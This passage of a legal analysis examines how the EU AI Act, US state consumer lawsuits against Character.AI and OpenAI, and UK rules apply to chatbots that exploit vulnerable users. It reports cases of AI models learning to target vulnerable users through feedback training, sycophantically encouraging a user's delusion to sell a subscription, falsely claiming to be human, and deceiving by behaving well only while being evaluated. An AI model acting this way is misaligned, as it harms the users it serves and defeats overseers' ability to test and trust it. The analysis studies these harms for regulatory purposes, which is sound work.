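A company can also vary the price. When Luguri and Strahilevitz used dark patterns, raising the price did not change how many people accepted. Someone persuaded by a plan's merits should care what it costs, so indifference to price is a good sign that something other than the merits is producing the sale.

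The same checks would work on an assistant trained to sell, provided the company compares groups of customers instead of looking only at the average. But an enforcer would probably have nothing like Amazon's internal messages, which people wrote because they had designed the pages, seen the results and argued about them. If a model adjusts its own sales talk, there may be no uneasy designer and no memo rejecting a clearer version. An unfairness claim could still succeed without such evidence, because it depends on the injury, but large penalties and personal liability for executives would be much harder to obtain. In the EU, enforcers can also use the AI Act, which has its own ban on exploiting vulnerabilities and applies alongside the directive.

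## The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The Dutch regulator judged Fortnite's shop under rules that apply to all traders, whereas the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates the software itself. Most of its duties depend on how risky a system is, but Article 5 bans a few practices outright. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities, and Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that manipulate or deceive people, whether or not they are vulnerable.

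Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them to help the authorities that enforce the bans, and they directly address behaviour that a system learns without anyone intending it.

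### What an enforcer must show

Under the exploitation ban, an enforcer has to establish five things:

1. A company placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. A person or group is vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The system exploits that vulnerability.
4. The exploitation has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the person's behaviour.
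5. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the exploitation to the changed behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm.

An adaptive assistant easily meets the first condition. The ban covers both general-purpose and specialised chatbots, including free and open-source systems, which are exempt from most of the Act. It would not cover a human salesperson who did the same thing, and it probably would not cover a shop timer that only counts down from 24 hours.

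### Who counts as vulnerable

The Commission accepts that a vulnerability can be cognitive, emotional or physical, but it must result from belonging to one of the listed groups. A "specific" social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a disadvantaged group, rather than an individual's personal circumstances. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission adds that temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may count. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely.

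The table applies this reading to some typical users. The Commission did not discuss all of them.

| User | Covered by the exploitation ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old | Yes | Everyone under 18 is a child |
| A borrower who cannot keep up with their debts | Probably | Over-indebtedness may count even if it is temporary |
| A customer having an expensive month | Probably not | This is not membership of a disadvantaged group |
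| A lonely person | No | The Commission excludes loneliness |
| A recently bereaved person | Probably not | Anyone can be bereaved, so the reasoning about loneliness fits |
| A compulsive gambler | Uncertain | The disorder might count as a long-term mental impairment, and heavy debts might count separately |
| A gullible person | No | The Act does not list credulity |

The ban's list of vulnerabilities matches the experiments poorly. Of the four difficulties that customers disclosed in Jiang and colleagues' study, only lack of money fits the list easily, though it was the weakness the models exploited most. The ban would not cover the gullible users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, although the EU's consumer directive protects credulous people.

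### Exploitation that nobody planned

The Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use" of a vulnerability in a harmful way. This definition does not depend on anyone's state of mind. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot meant to hold personalised conversations picks up on the discontent of migrant users and pushes them towards extremist views. Nothing in the example suggests that the company wanted this.

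Companies could base their best counterargument on the same guidelines, by saying that targeting a system learns in training is accidental. If accidental bias in the training data leads a system to treat poor people worse, the Commission does not automatically regard this as exploitation, because the system is not specifically targeting them. It distinguishes this from targeting that is deliberately designed or that works through close proxies for disadvantage, such as postcodes.

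That argument is not very convincing. An assistant that gives older customers bad advice because it misreads their old-fashioned phrasing is biased, but one that sells them the most expensive insurance because they rarely complain is taking advantage of their weakness, and training has reinforced this behaviour because it worked. According to the Commission, accidental bias also becomes exploitation when a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in a disadvantaged situation and that they are likely to suffer significant harm, but does not take appropriate steps to correct it.

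Whether the ban applies can also depend on which cue the model uses to target users. The Commission says that the ban does not cover targeting by general characteristics such as someone's model of phone or how often they travel, even if these give some indication of income. In one version of Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to target users whose favourite colour was red. If liking red correlated with poverty or disability among an assistant's users, an enforcer could call it a proxy. Otherwise the exploitation ban would not apply, however badly the assistant treated the users it targeted.

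### Distorted behaviour

Because the Act includes the words "or the effect", an enforcer does not have to prove that anyone wanted to change the user's behaviour. The Commission also says that the objective can be an implicit one pursued by the system itself. Justice Edelman similarly suggested in the Australian college case that a court can assess a system's intention as though the system were a person.

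The influence must be substantial, but it need not have happened yet. An authority can rely on scientific knowledge and on information about how people respond to the system in real life. The experiments in which chatbots changed people's financial choices would be relevant evidence, although none tested people in a crisis.

Authorities should normally ask how an average member of the affected group would react, as they do in consumer law. When manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission lets them ask how a particular individual would react instead. That approach suits a private chat better than the consumer directive's vulnerability test, which requires a "clearly identifiable group".

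### How much harm is significant

The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission says it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and that authorities should consider its severity, how many people it affects, and whether it builds up over time or can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually not enough, but authorities should also consider who is harmed, since harm that is minor for most people may be significant for a child or a disabled person.

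The requirement of significant harm may be the hardest condition to meet in ordinary consumer cases. An airline customer who took the voucher instead of the refund would be $270 worse off. If that left them unable to pay the rent, the harm could well be significant. For most people the loss would only be annoying, and they would have to rely on consumer law, which does not require significant harm.

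Small losses to many people are also difficult to add up. Suppose an assistant costs each of 500,000 people in poverty €30, or €15 million in total. The American FTC could treat this as a substantial injury, because it counts small harms to many people. The Commission also considers scale relevant, but it says the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case, and a €30 loss probably isn't. If the assistant cost the same person €30 every week, the loss would be €1,560 a year, and the case would be much stronger.

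### The separate ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) may still protect people whom the exploitation ban leaves out. It covers subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, as well as "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive ones. The victim need not belong to a particular group, but the technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision. The exploitation ban does not require this impairment, because the Commission assumes that vulnerable people are already less able to make informed decisions. The condition of significant harm applies to both bans.

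The Commission wants authorities to use the manipulation ban if a technique would work on anybody, and the exploitation ban if a system targets one of the listed groups. These are some of its examples under the two bans, though it stresses that every case depends on its facts.

| Kind of system | Likely to be prohibited | Likely to be allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | Uses a human-like manner to be more engaging, without making serious harm likely |
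| Wellbeing chatbot | Leads some users to exercise dangerously, without rest or water | Uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking |
| Financial service | Advertises predatory products to people in dire financial trouble | Uses a customer's age or finances to protect them, in line with other laws |
| Children's product | Rewards a child for increasingly dangerous challenges | Helps a child learn or play |

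The Commission's treatment of companion apps suggests that a goodbye designed to keep the user talking would not by itself breach the ban. The most effective farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept people talking for about a minute and a half. An enforcer would need evidence of a worse effect, such as lasting dependence.

The Commission interprets "purposefully" as a description of the technique, although the word seems to require intent. The technique must be designed to control behaviour in a way that undermines free choice, or must "objectively aim" to do so. A system can therefore break the ban without any human intending it to manipulate people. One reason the Commission gives is that training on human feedback can be "gamed" through manipulation, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment. In another of the Commission's examples, a system learns to deceive by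 recognising when someone is evaluating it and behaving well only until the evaluation ends.

A defendant would reply that this interpretation ignores the word "purposefully", which legislators chose to include in the manipulation ban. The Commission also weakens its position by saying that authorities should read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. It also makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. A court may well accept liability without intent under the exploitation ban, which does not contain the word "purposefully", but it is less likely to do so under the manipulation ban.

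### Whether learned targeting is an outside factor

Recital 29 contains a possible defence. According to the Commission, a company is not responsible for distorted behaviour or harm caused by factors outside the AI system that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. For example, a company that designs and tests a system carefully may still be unable to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in their private life.

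This defence does not fit learned targeting, because behaviour that a model learns in training is part of the system. If an assistant uses a user's bereavement to sell something, that use is part of the system's behaviour, even though the death itself is an outside event. Once the user has mentioned the death in the chat, the company can hardly say that it lies beyond the user's interactions with the system.

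A developer has a stronger argument from foreseeability when the Commission assesses whether harm was reasonably likely. The Commission then considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. Constructive knowledge therefore matters, even though the Act mentions only objective and effect.

A large developer that trains on users' ratings would now struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. The Commission described it in February 2025 and cited earlier research on models that game their rewards. Williams and colleagues published their experiment the same year, and OpenAI published its account of the GPT-4o update that May. The developer need only have been able to foresee the harm, even if it could not have guessed that its model would target people who like red.

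The developer's strongest remaining argument is that researchers have shown learned targeting only in simulations, so serious harm to real users was not reasonably likely. This is somewhat persuasive, particularly for an assistant that sells cheap goods. It is less persuasive for one that talks to people about debt or illness, because the Commission recommends precaution when evidence is uncertain and vulnerable groups could suffer significant harm.

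### Who answers for the assistant

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The "deployer" is the business that uses the system. A model's developer is often the provider and the operator is usually the deployer, but an airline that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own brand may be both.

The Commission expects providers not to release systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. Providers should build in safeguards, forbid prohibited uses in their contracts and act when they learn of misuse. Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or bypass its safeguards. Beyond this, the Commission says responsibility should depend on who is best placed to prevent the harm.

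That is sensible but vague, and Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows how each company could blame the other. The operator can say it asked only for sales and cannot inspect the training, while the developer can say it did not know what the operator would tell the assistant to sell. An authority might accept both explanations, leaving nobody responsible for the harm.

Neither excuse is very good, since both companies can test the assistant with sales goals beforehand. An operator that keeps training the assistant on its customers' ratings is in the best position to notice a change. The Commission says that companies must comply throughout the system's life, so passing a test at launch would not be enough.

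### The arguments for a wider and a narrower ban

Much of the argument over how broadly EU law should define vulnerability has concerned the Digital Fairness Act. In Computer Weekly's *EU law could usher in transformative change to digital ecosystems*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, argues that vulnerability is inherent to today's digital world because companies have so much more power and information than their users. Adaptive assistants strengthen this argument, since a model can find and use a weakness that nobody thought to list.

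The threshold of significant harm is also open to criticism. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC puts the cost to consumers of unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year, or about €18 for each person in the EU. Some people lose far more than the average, but a rule that requires serious individual harm will miss many of the losses in that total.

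Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law addresses these harms, according to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025). The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) similarly calls extra rules on vulnerability redundant and warns about their harm to privacy.

The companies are partly right about Article 5. The consumer directive already covers credulity and small losses, and threatening a shop with a fine of 7% of its turnover every time its assistant oversold a pair of shoes would be excessive. But consumer law is about commercial decisions. If a free chatbot persuades a lonely person to give up medical treatment, there may be no purchase, and the exploitation ban does not cover loneliness. That leaves the manipulation ban, which contains the awkward word "purposefully". The rest of the AI Act adds little.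 The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the duties the Act normally places on chatbots as minimal.

A reasonable compromise would be to drop the list of vulnerable groups from Article 5(1)(b) but keep the threshold of significant harm. The ban would then protect people who are grieving, lonely or addicted when the harm is significant, and leave lesser harms to consumer law.

### Fines, authorities and the 2026 amendments

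A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum therefore applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. The penalty rules have applied since 2 August 2025.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, using powers that come partly from EU product safety law. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. If a case affects other countries, the authority must inform its counterparts there and the European Commission, which can decide whether the system is prohibited. The Commission believes the bans have direct effect, meaning that people can rely on them in national courts and ask for an injunction without waiting for a regulator.

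In June 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital rules. Parliament voted for the changes in the middle of the month, and the Council, which represents national governments, had given its final approval by the 29th, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the package keeps the law's main provisions. The package also added two bans to Article 5, immediately after the ban on exploitation. One covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

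The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the ban on intimate images, which does not require proof of distorted behaviour or significant harm. An enforcer must show what the system generates and that the person did not consent. EU legislators can therefore ban AI conduct in much simpler terms than they used for exploitation, though an image is easier to identify than a conversation that took advantage of someone.

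Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta how nudification apps reach users through their platforms. Those questions do not concern assistants that exploit vulnerable customers.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, could fill some of these gaps through consumer law. Its reworded vulnerability test includes any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Bereavement would often qualify, and a severe gambling problem probably would too, but loneliness is less certain. The proposal keeps the substance of the current directive, so what a trader could have foreseen would presumably still matter when a practice affects only vulnerable people.

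The proposal also contains a general ban on manipulative design. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Breaking this rule would automatically count as an unfair practice. The word "likely" suggests that liability depends on the design's effect, and the rule does not depend on a list of vulnerable groups. It is less clear whether a chatbot's replies are part of the interface or merely appear in it, but "operate" is a broad word, and it would be odd if a trader could escape the rule by putting the manipulation in the conversation.

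The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. That is slightly below the AI Act's maximum, but such a case might be easier to win because the enforcer would not have to prove significant harm.

A general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities would have been particularly useful against learned targeting. The option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included this ban, but according to the blog, the Commission left it out of the article on advertising.

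The proposed Digital Fairness Act deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). An example would be a program that shops for its user, as opposed to a trader's own sales assistant. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents and personalised prices are involved. Traders would have 12 months to prepare after the final version enters into force.

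## State lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

American states have accused chatbot companies of exploiting children and other vulnerable people, and have sued them under consumer protection statutes that date from the 1970s. Most of these allegations are still unproven, and the main rulings so far have decided only whether such cases may go ahead.

### From an inquiry to lawsuits

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders for a fact-finding study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies, warning that sycophantic and delusional replies might violate state law. Such a letter matters under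 rules based on constructive knowledge, because a company that has received it cannot easily say that nobody had raised the problem, although the letter does not prove anything about any chatbot.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in January 2026. In June a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI, and Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT feigns compassion while preying on teenagers and the vulnerable (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states used the same lawyers and that their complaints share long passages, so the suits do not represent eight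 independent investigations.

California followed in November with a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

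### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to artificial characters created by the company or other users. Many imitate celebrities or cartoon figures, and some call themselves therapists. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites more than 20 million monthly users. The state alleges that the product exploits "the developmental vulnerabilities of children and other susceptible users", and that the company knew or should have known of these vulnerabilities.

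The first of Kentucky's five counts rests mainly on what Character.AI said about safety. The company stated on its website that its product should never produce replies likely to harm users. In 2023 Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, said the product would be very helpful to people who are "lonely or depressed". The state alleges that characters told users they were real people, encouraged self-harm and had sexual conversations with minors. If Kentucky can prove this, the deception claim is fairly simple. The court would compare the company's promises with what its software did, as in the Trivago case.

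In the second count, Kentucky alleges that the company exploited children by using chatbots that imitate friendship to draw out personal details, then using those conversations to train its model and earn subscription revenue. The state calls this deliberate targeting of minors. Two more counts concern privacy, and in the last the state seeks the profits from the alleged conduct.

Kentucky says little about the "other susceptible users" after the introduction. Nearly all the examples involve children, as does the exploitation count. The deception count would cover a depressed adult who believed the safety promises, but Kentucky offers no separate theory that such a person was exploited.

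### Florida's case against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

The main unfairness count is largely about design. The practices it lists include inadequate age checks and safety testing, a lack of warnings, features that encourage compulsive use, and a chatbot that falsely presents itself as having human emotions. Florida courts treat a practice as unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers. This test is looser than the federal one, but the state argues that OpenAI's conduct meets both.

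Florida bases its unconscionability count on the two-part test from the Walker-Thomas furniture case. It argues that users had no meaningful choice because OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and does not give people a reasonable chance to understand the product. That is plausible, but it is true of almost every website. The test also requires one-sided terms, and for these Florida points to misleading safety claims and missing safeguards. Neither is a contract term, though a false claim is deception and a missing safeguard may be unfair. The count would be more likely to succeed if the court read the statute's ban on "unconscionable acts or practices" as going beyond contract law, as Australian courts have read theirs.

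The deception count is based on OpenAI's statements that safety is core to its mission, its claims about what ChatGPT can do, and ChatGPT's use of emotional language and the word "I".

One of Florida's examples resembles an ordinary complaint about sales tactics. Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, came to believe after long conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and that he upgraded immediately. A former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chats found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. If this is accurate, ChatGPT sold Brooks a subscription by encouraging a delusion. It does not establish that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to sell this way, or that ChatGPT pushed subscriptions harder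 on deluded users than on others.

### Which counts need purpose

The table covers both complaints. Its last column lists the state of mind the law usually requires, which is often less than the states allege.

| Count | What it mainly rests on | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: unfair and deceptive practices | Safety statements and missing warnings | The ban mentions none; penalties require a willful violation |
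| Kentucky: exploiting children's data | Chatbots designed to seem like friends | The same |
| Kentucky: privacy (two counts) | Collecting children's data without parental consent | For one of the laws, knowledge that the user is a child |
| Kentucky: unjust enrichment | Profits from the other conduct | None |
| Florida: unfairness | Design, testing, warnings and age checks | None for a court order; "knew or should have known" for penalties |
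| Florida: unconscionability | Standard terms, design and safety claims | The same |
| Florida: deception | Statements, omissions and human-like behaviour | The same |
| Florida: children's data | Breach of a federal privacy rule | Actual knowledge that users are under 13, unless the service is aimed at children |
| Florida: negligence and gross negligence | Careless design and testing | Foreseeable harm; for gross negligence, conscious disregard of it |
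| Florida: product liability (two counts) | Defective design and missing warnings | No intent, though foreseeability matters |
| Florida: fraudulent misrepresentation | Claims that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | Knowledge that the claim was false, and intent that people rely on it |
| Florida: public nuisance | Harm to public health | Unreasonable conduct |

Only the fraud count clearly requires purpose, and that purpose is to make people believe a safety claim, not to exploit anyone. In that count, Florida alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" would normally be too weak for fraud. Kentucky's first two counts may require more than the wording of the ban suggests, because some Kentucky courts have required at least gross negligence in private cases.

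### How the behaviour arose

Both states allege that the conduct was purposeful, although they rarely need to prove this. The Florida Attorney General describes ChatGPT's sycophancy as a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". Florida alleges that OpenAI wanted long conversations because they bring in training data and subscriptions.

OpenAI says it did not intend the flattery in its GPT-4o update. Florida quotes the company's admission that the replies were overly supportive, but treats the sycophancy as a design choice. Each account may be partly right, since a company can aim for engagement without choosing flattery as the means. To prove that the flattery was planned, Florida would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI saw that it brought users back and kept it for that reason.

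Some of the state's other evidence makes it less likely that OpenAI planned the model's behaviour. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day, cut months of safety testing to a week, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this is good evidence of carelessness, but a company that did not take the time to find out how its model behaved is less likely to have designed that behaviour in detail.

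Kentucky's complaint has a similar tension. It alleges that Character Technologies intentionally programmed its system to imitate human personalities and emotions. It also alleges that training on vast amounts of unfiltered internet text created an obvious risk of harmful replies, and quotes Shazeer comparing the work to alchemy, where you try something and see what happens. The company clearly chose to make the system imitate people, but the worst conversations look more like a risk it took.

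Neither state alleges learned targeting in the strict sense. They say that vulnerable people suffered more, but not that the chatbots treated them worse than other users. Kentucky does allege that Character Technologies trained its model on children's conversations, but it treats this as a misuse of their data and does not connect the training to the manipulative replies. Florida points out that ChatGPT's memory was on by default and let it reinforce whatever a user had told it. Lawyers could look for the missing evidence once the companies have to hand over documents, and experts with access to the models could test them with paired messages like those of Jiang and colleagues.

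Alleging that OpenAI acted on purpose gives Florida a better story for a jury and supports punitive damages and personal claims against executives. But OpenAI may then concentrate on disproving that it had a plan, which Florida doesn't need to prove for most of its counts.

### When "willful" includes "should have known"

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer statute. The statute treats a violation as willful even if it wasn't deliberate, as long as the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida could therefore seek penalties against a company that never looked for a problem and so had no memos like Amazon's.

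Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court found a willful violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, though OpenAI would dispute that way of counting. Kentucky's maximum is $2,000 for each willful violation. The state cites no definition of "willful" equivalent to Florida's, so it may have to prove more.

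Florida's rule still requires some fault. The state has to show that the company should have known the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which presumably means it should also have known the conduct was happening. This is no longer difficult to show for sycophancy, given the attorneys general's letter and OpenAI's own published account. It would be harder to show for a model that had learned to exploit people who like the colour red, because the state would have to persuade the court that reasonable testing would have found this behaviour.

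### A retiree who trusted a chatbot

The state complaints are mostly about young people, but in August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. On Facebook Messenger he talked to "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious Meta chatbot that told him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out to visit, fell while hurrying to catch a train, and died three days later. Reuters also reported that Meta's internal rules did not forbid its chatbots from claiming to be real people.

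A chatbot's claim to be human is false no matter who reads it. Florida's deception count against OpenAI includes a milder version of this complaint. Meta could reply that it labelled its character as AI and that a reasonable adult would not have been fooled. Because Meta offered the character to everyone, a court following the FTC's approach would probably judge the chatbot's claims by their effect on a typical user, even though the person it was talking to had brain damage.

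No published evidence shows that the chatbot treated Wongbandue differently because of his impairment. He also bought nothing, and the harm was his death rather than a financial loss. For a case like his, a negligence claim or a flat ban on chatbots claiming to be human would probably be more useful than a law about exploitative sales.

### Safeguards and causation

The companies can argue that the states are suing over products that no longer exist. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step it called more conservative than its peers' practice, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and the Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the October suits may predate it. A company that keeps improving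 its safeguards does not appear to want to hurt children. American courts also generally refuse to treat a later improvement as proof of earlier fault, because doing so would discourage companies from making improvements.

The Kentucky Attorney General answers that children can get past the safeguards by giving a false birth date, and that a company that adopted them voluntarily can drop them. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some protections in the teenage version of ChatGPT did not work as intended. Even perfect safeguards today would mainly help a company oppose a court order about its future conduct, and would not excuse earlier violations.

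Causation is a more serious problem for the states. Florida relies heavily on the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length. In its November 2025 answer to his family's lawsuit, OpenAI said that his suicidal thoughts went back years, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms by getting around ChatGPT's protections. A suicide usually has several causes, and ChatGPT is so widely used that some people will talk to it shortly before suicides that would have happened anyway.

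Some of the research Florida cites is open to the same objection. In one four-week study, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

These arguments are strongest against the negligence and product liability counts. To prove deception, Florida only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The unfairness claim falls in between, because the state must show substantial injury but can rely on harm across many users. The argument that users are responsible for their own choices is weaker for children than for adults. OpenAI could also foresee that someone in despair might try to get around a warning.

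### Free speech

Chatbots produce words, and the First Amendment protects the right to read as well as to publish. American courts have usually refused to hold publishers and musicians liable when someone acts on a book or a song. The companies can argue that liability for chatbots would have the same effect as liability for authors, and that fear of lawsuits would lead them to make their assistants refuse to discuss suicide with people who need to talk about it.

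Character Technologies made the free speech argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with the company's characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

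Garcia's claim under Florida's consumer statute also survived, but Conway assumed the allegations were true without deciding whether they were. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the evidence. Florida is now using the same statute against OpenAI.

The following month, a Kentucky judge refused to dismiss the state's case against TikTok. In the Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Judge Kathryn Gabhart held that the First Amendment did not bar claims about the app's commercial design and marketing. She left open whether the evidence would show that the state was really trying to control TikTok's editorial choices. She also held that intentionally designing an app to exploit young users' developmental vulnerabilities, and causing them substantial injury, would be an unfair practice under Kentucky's statute.

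The ruling will help Kentucky against Character.AI, though it does not bind the judge in that case. It is less helpful for learned targeting, because Gabhart had to assume that TikTok's design was intentional. Kentucky's complaint about TikTok also concerns features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and does not depend on what any video said. But the complaints about chatbots quote the chatbots, so it is harder to argue that these complaints have nothing to do with speech.

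The free speech defence could be weaker for behaviour that a chatbot has learned. In a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI system. If a chatbot learns to pressure desperate people, and nobody at the company chose that behaviour or even knew about it, it is difficult to call it the company's expression. Users' right to receive information would still matter, but it is a poor reason to protect sales pressure that they do not recognise.

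### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. TikTok relied on it because users make the videos. The Scott Circuit Court rejected the defence at this stage, reasoning that the state was suing over TikTok's own design choices and safety statements.

Chatbot companies have a weaker version of this defence, because their own models generate the replies. Character.AI's best argument is that users create many of the characters, giving each one a name, a description and sample dialogue, and then steer the conversation. The Kentucky Attorney General replies that the company controls the model's training and filters, so the words that reach a child come from the company's own system. This seems right for most conversations, though a character that a user wrote to be cruel would be a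 closer case. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*.

The argument creates a problem for the states. Kentucky says Section 230 does not protect the company because the company has full control over its system, which may be hard to reconcile with evidence that the model learned things nobody intended. The states would be safer arguing that a company is responsible for what its model writes even when the company did not foresee it.

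### What bankruptcy leaves for the states

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026. American bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a consumer protection case against a bankrupt company and win a judgment, but the state has to wait with the other creditors to collect any money. In early December the company announced that a bidder had offered more than $32 million for its platform, subject to the court's approval. At Kentucky's maximum of $2,000 per willful violation, penalties for 16,000 violations would total $32 million, roughly the amount of the bid.

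Orders about future conduct may matter more than money. On 14 October a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors' access, and asked for protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale of users' data, as Giella reports. The company has since said that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the buyer.

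Kentucky also sued Shazeer and his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas. The company's bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect them. The state alleges that they knew of the dangers because Google, their former employer, had refused to release similar chatbots. Kentucky would have to prove each man's own part in the conduct, which is harder than proving what the product did.

The models were for sale as well. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data it used to build them. The buyer may also acquire a model that has learned to keep lonely people talking, and an order against the old company will not change that behaviour unless the buyer has to retrain the model or stop using it.

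## Duties to look for harm: the UK Consumer Duty and chatbot statutes

The states that sued Character.AI and OpenAI acted after users were harmed, and may spend years establishing what the companies knew. A regulator can instead require a business to find out how its vulnerable customers are faring, so that failing to look is itself a breach. In Britain, the Gambling Commission requires this of online betting companies, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires it across retail finance, including banks, lenders, insurers and investment firms.

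### What the Consumer Duty requires

The FCA's Consumer Duty, introduced in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives, according to TLT's *How is the FCA planning to regulate AI*.

The rule on foreseeable harm is a constructive-knowledge standard like several others. The monitoring rules go further. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) explains that firms must regularly review their customers' outcomes, identify groups that are doing badly and find out why. They should act if one group gets worse outcomes than another from the same product. The FCA does not have to show that a firm wanted the difference or knew about it, and a firm that never made the comparison may be in breach even if no customer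 has lost money.

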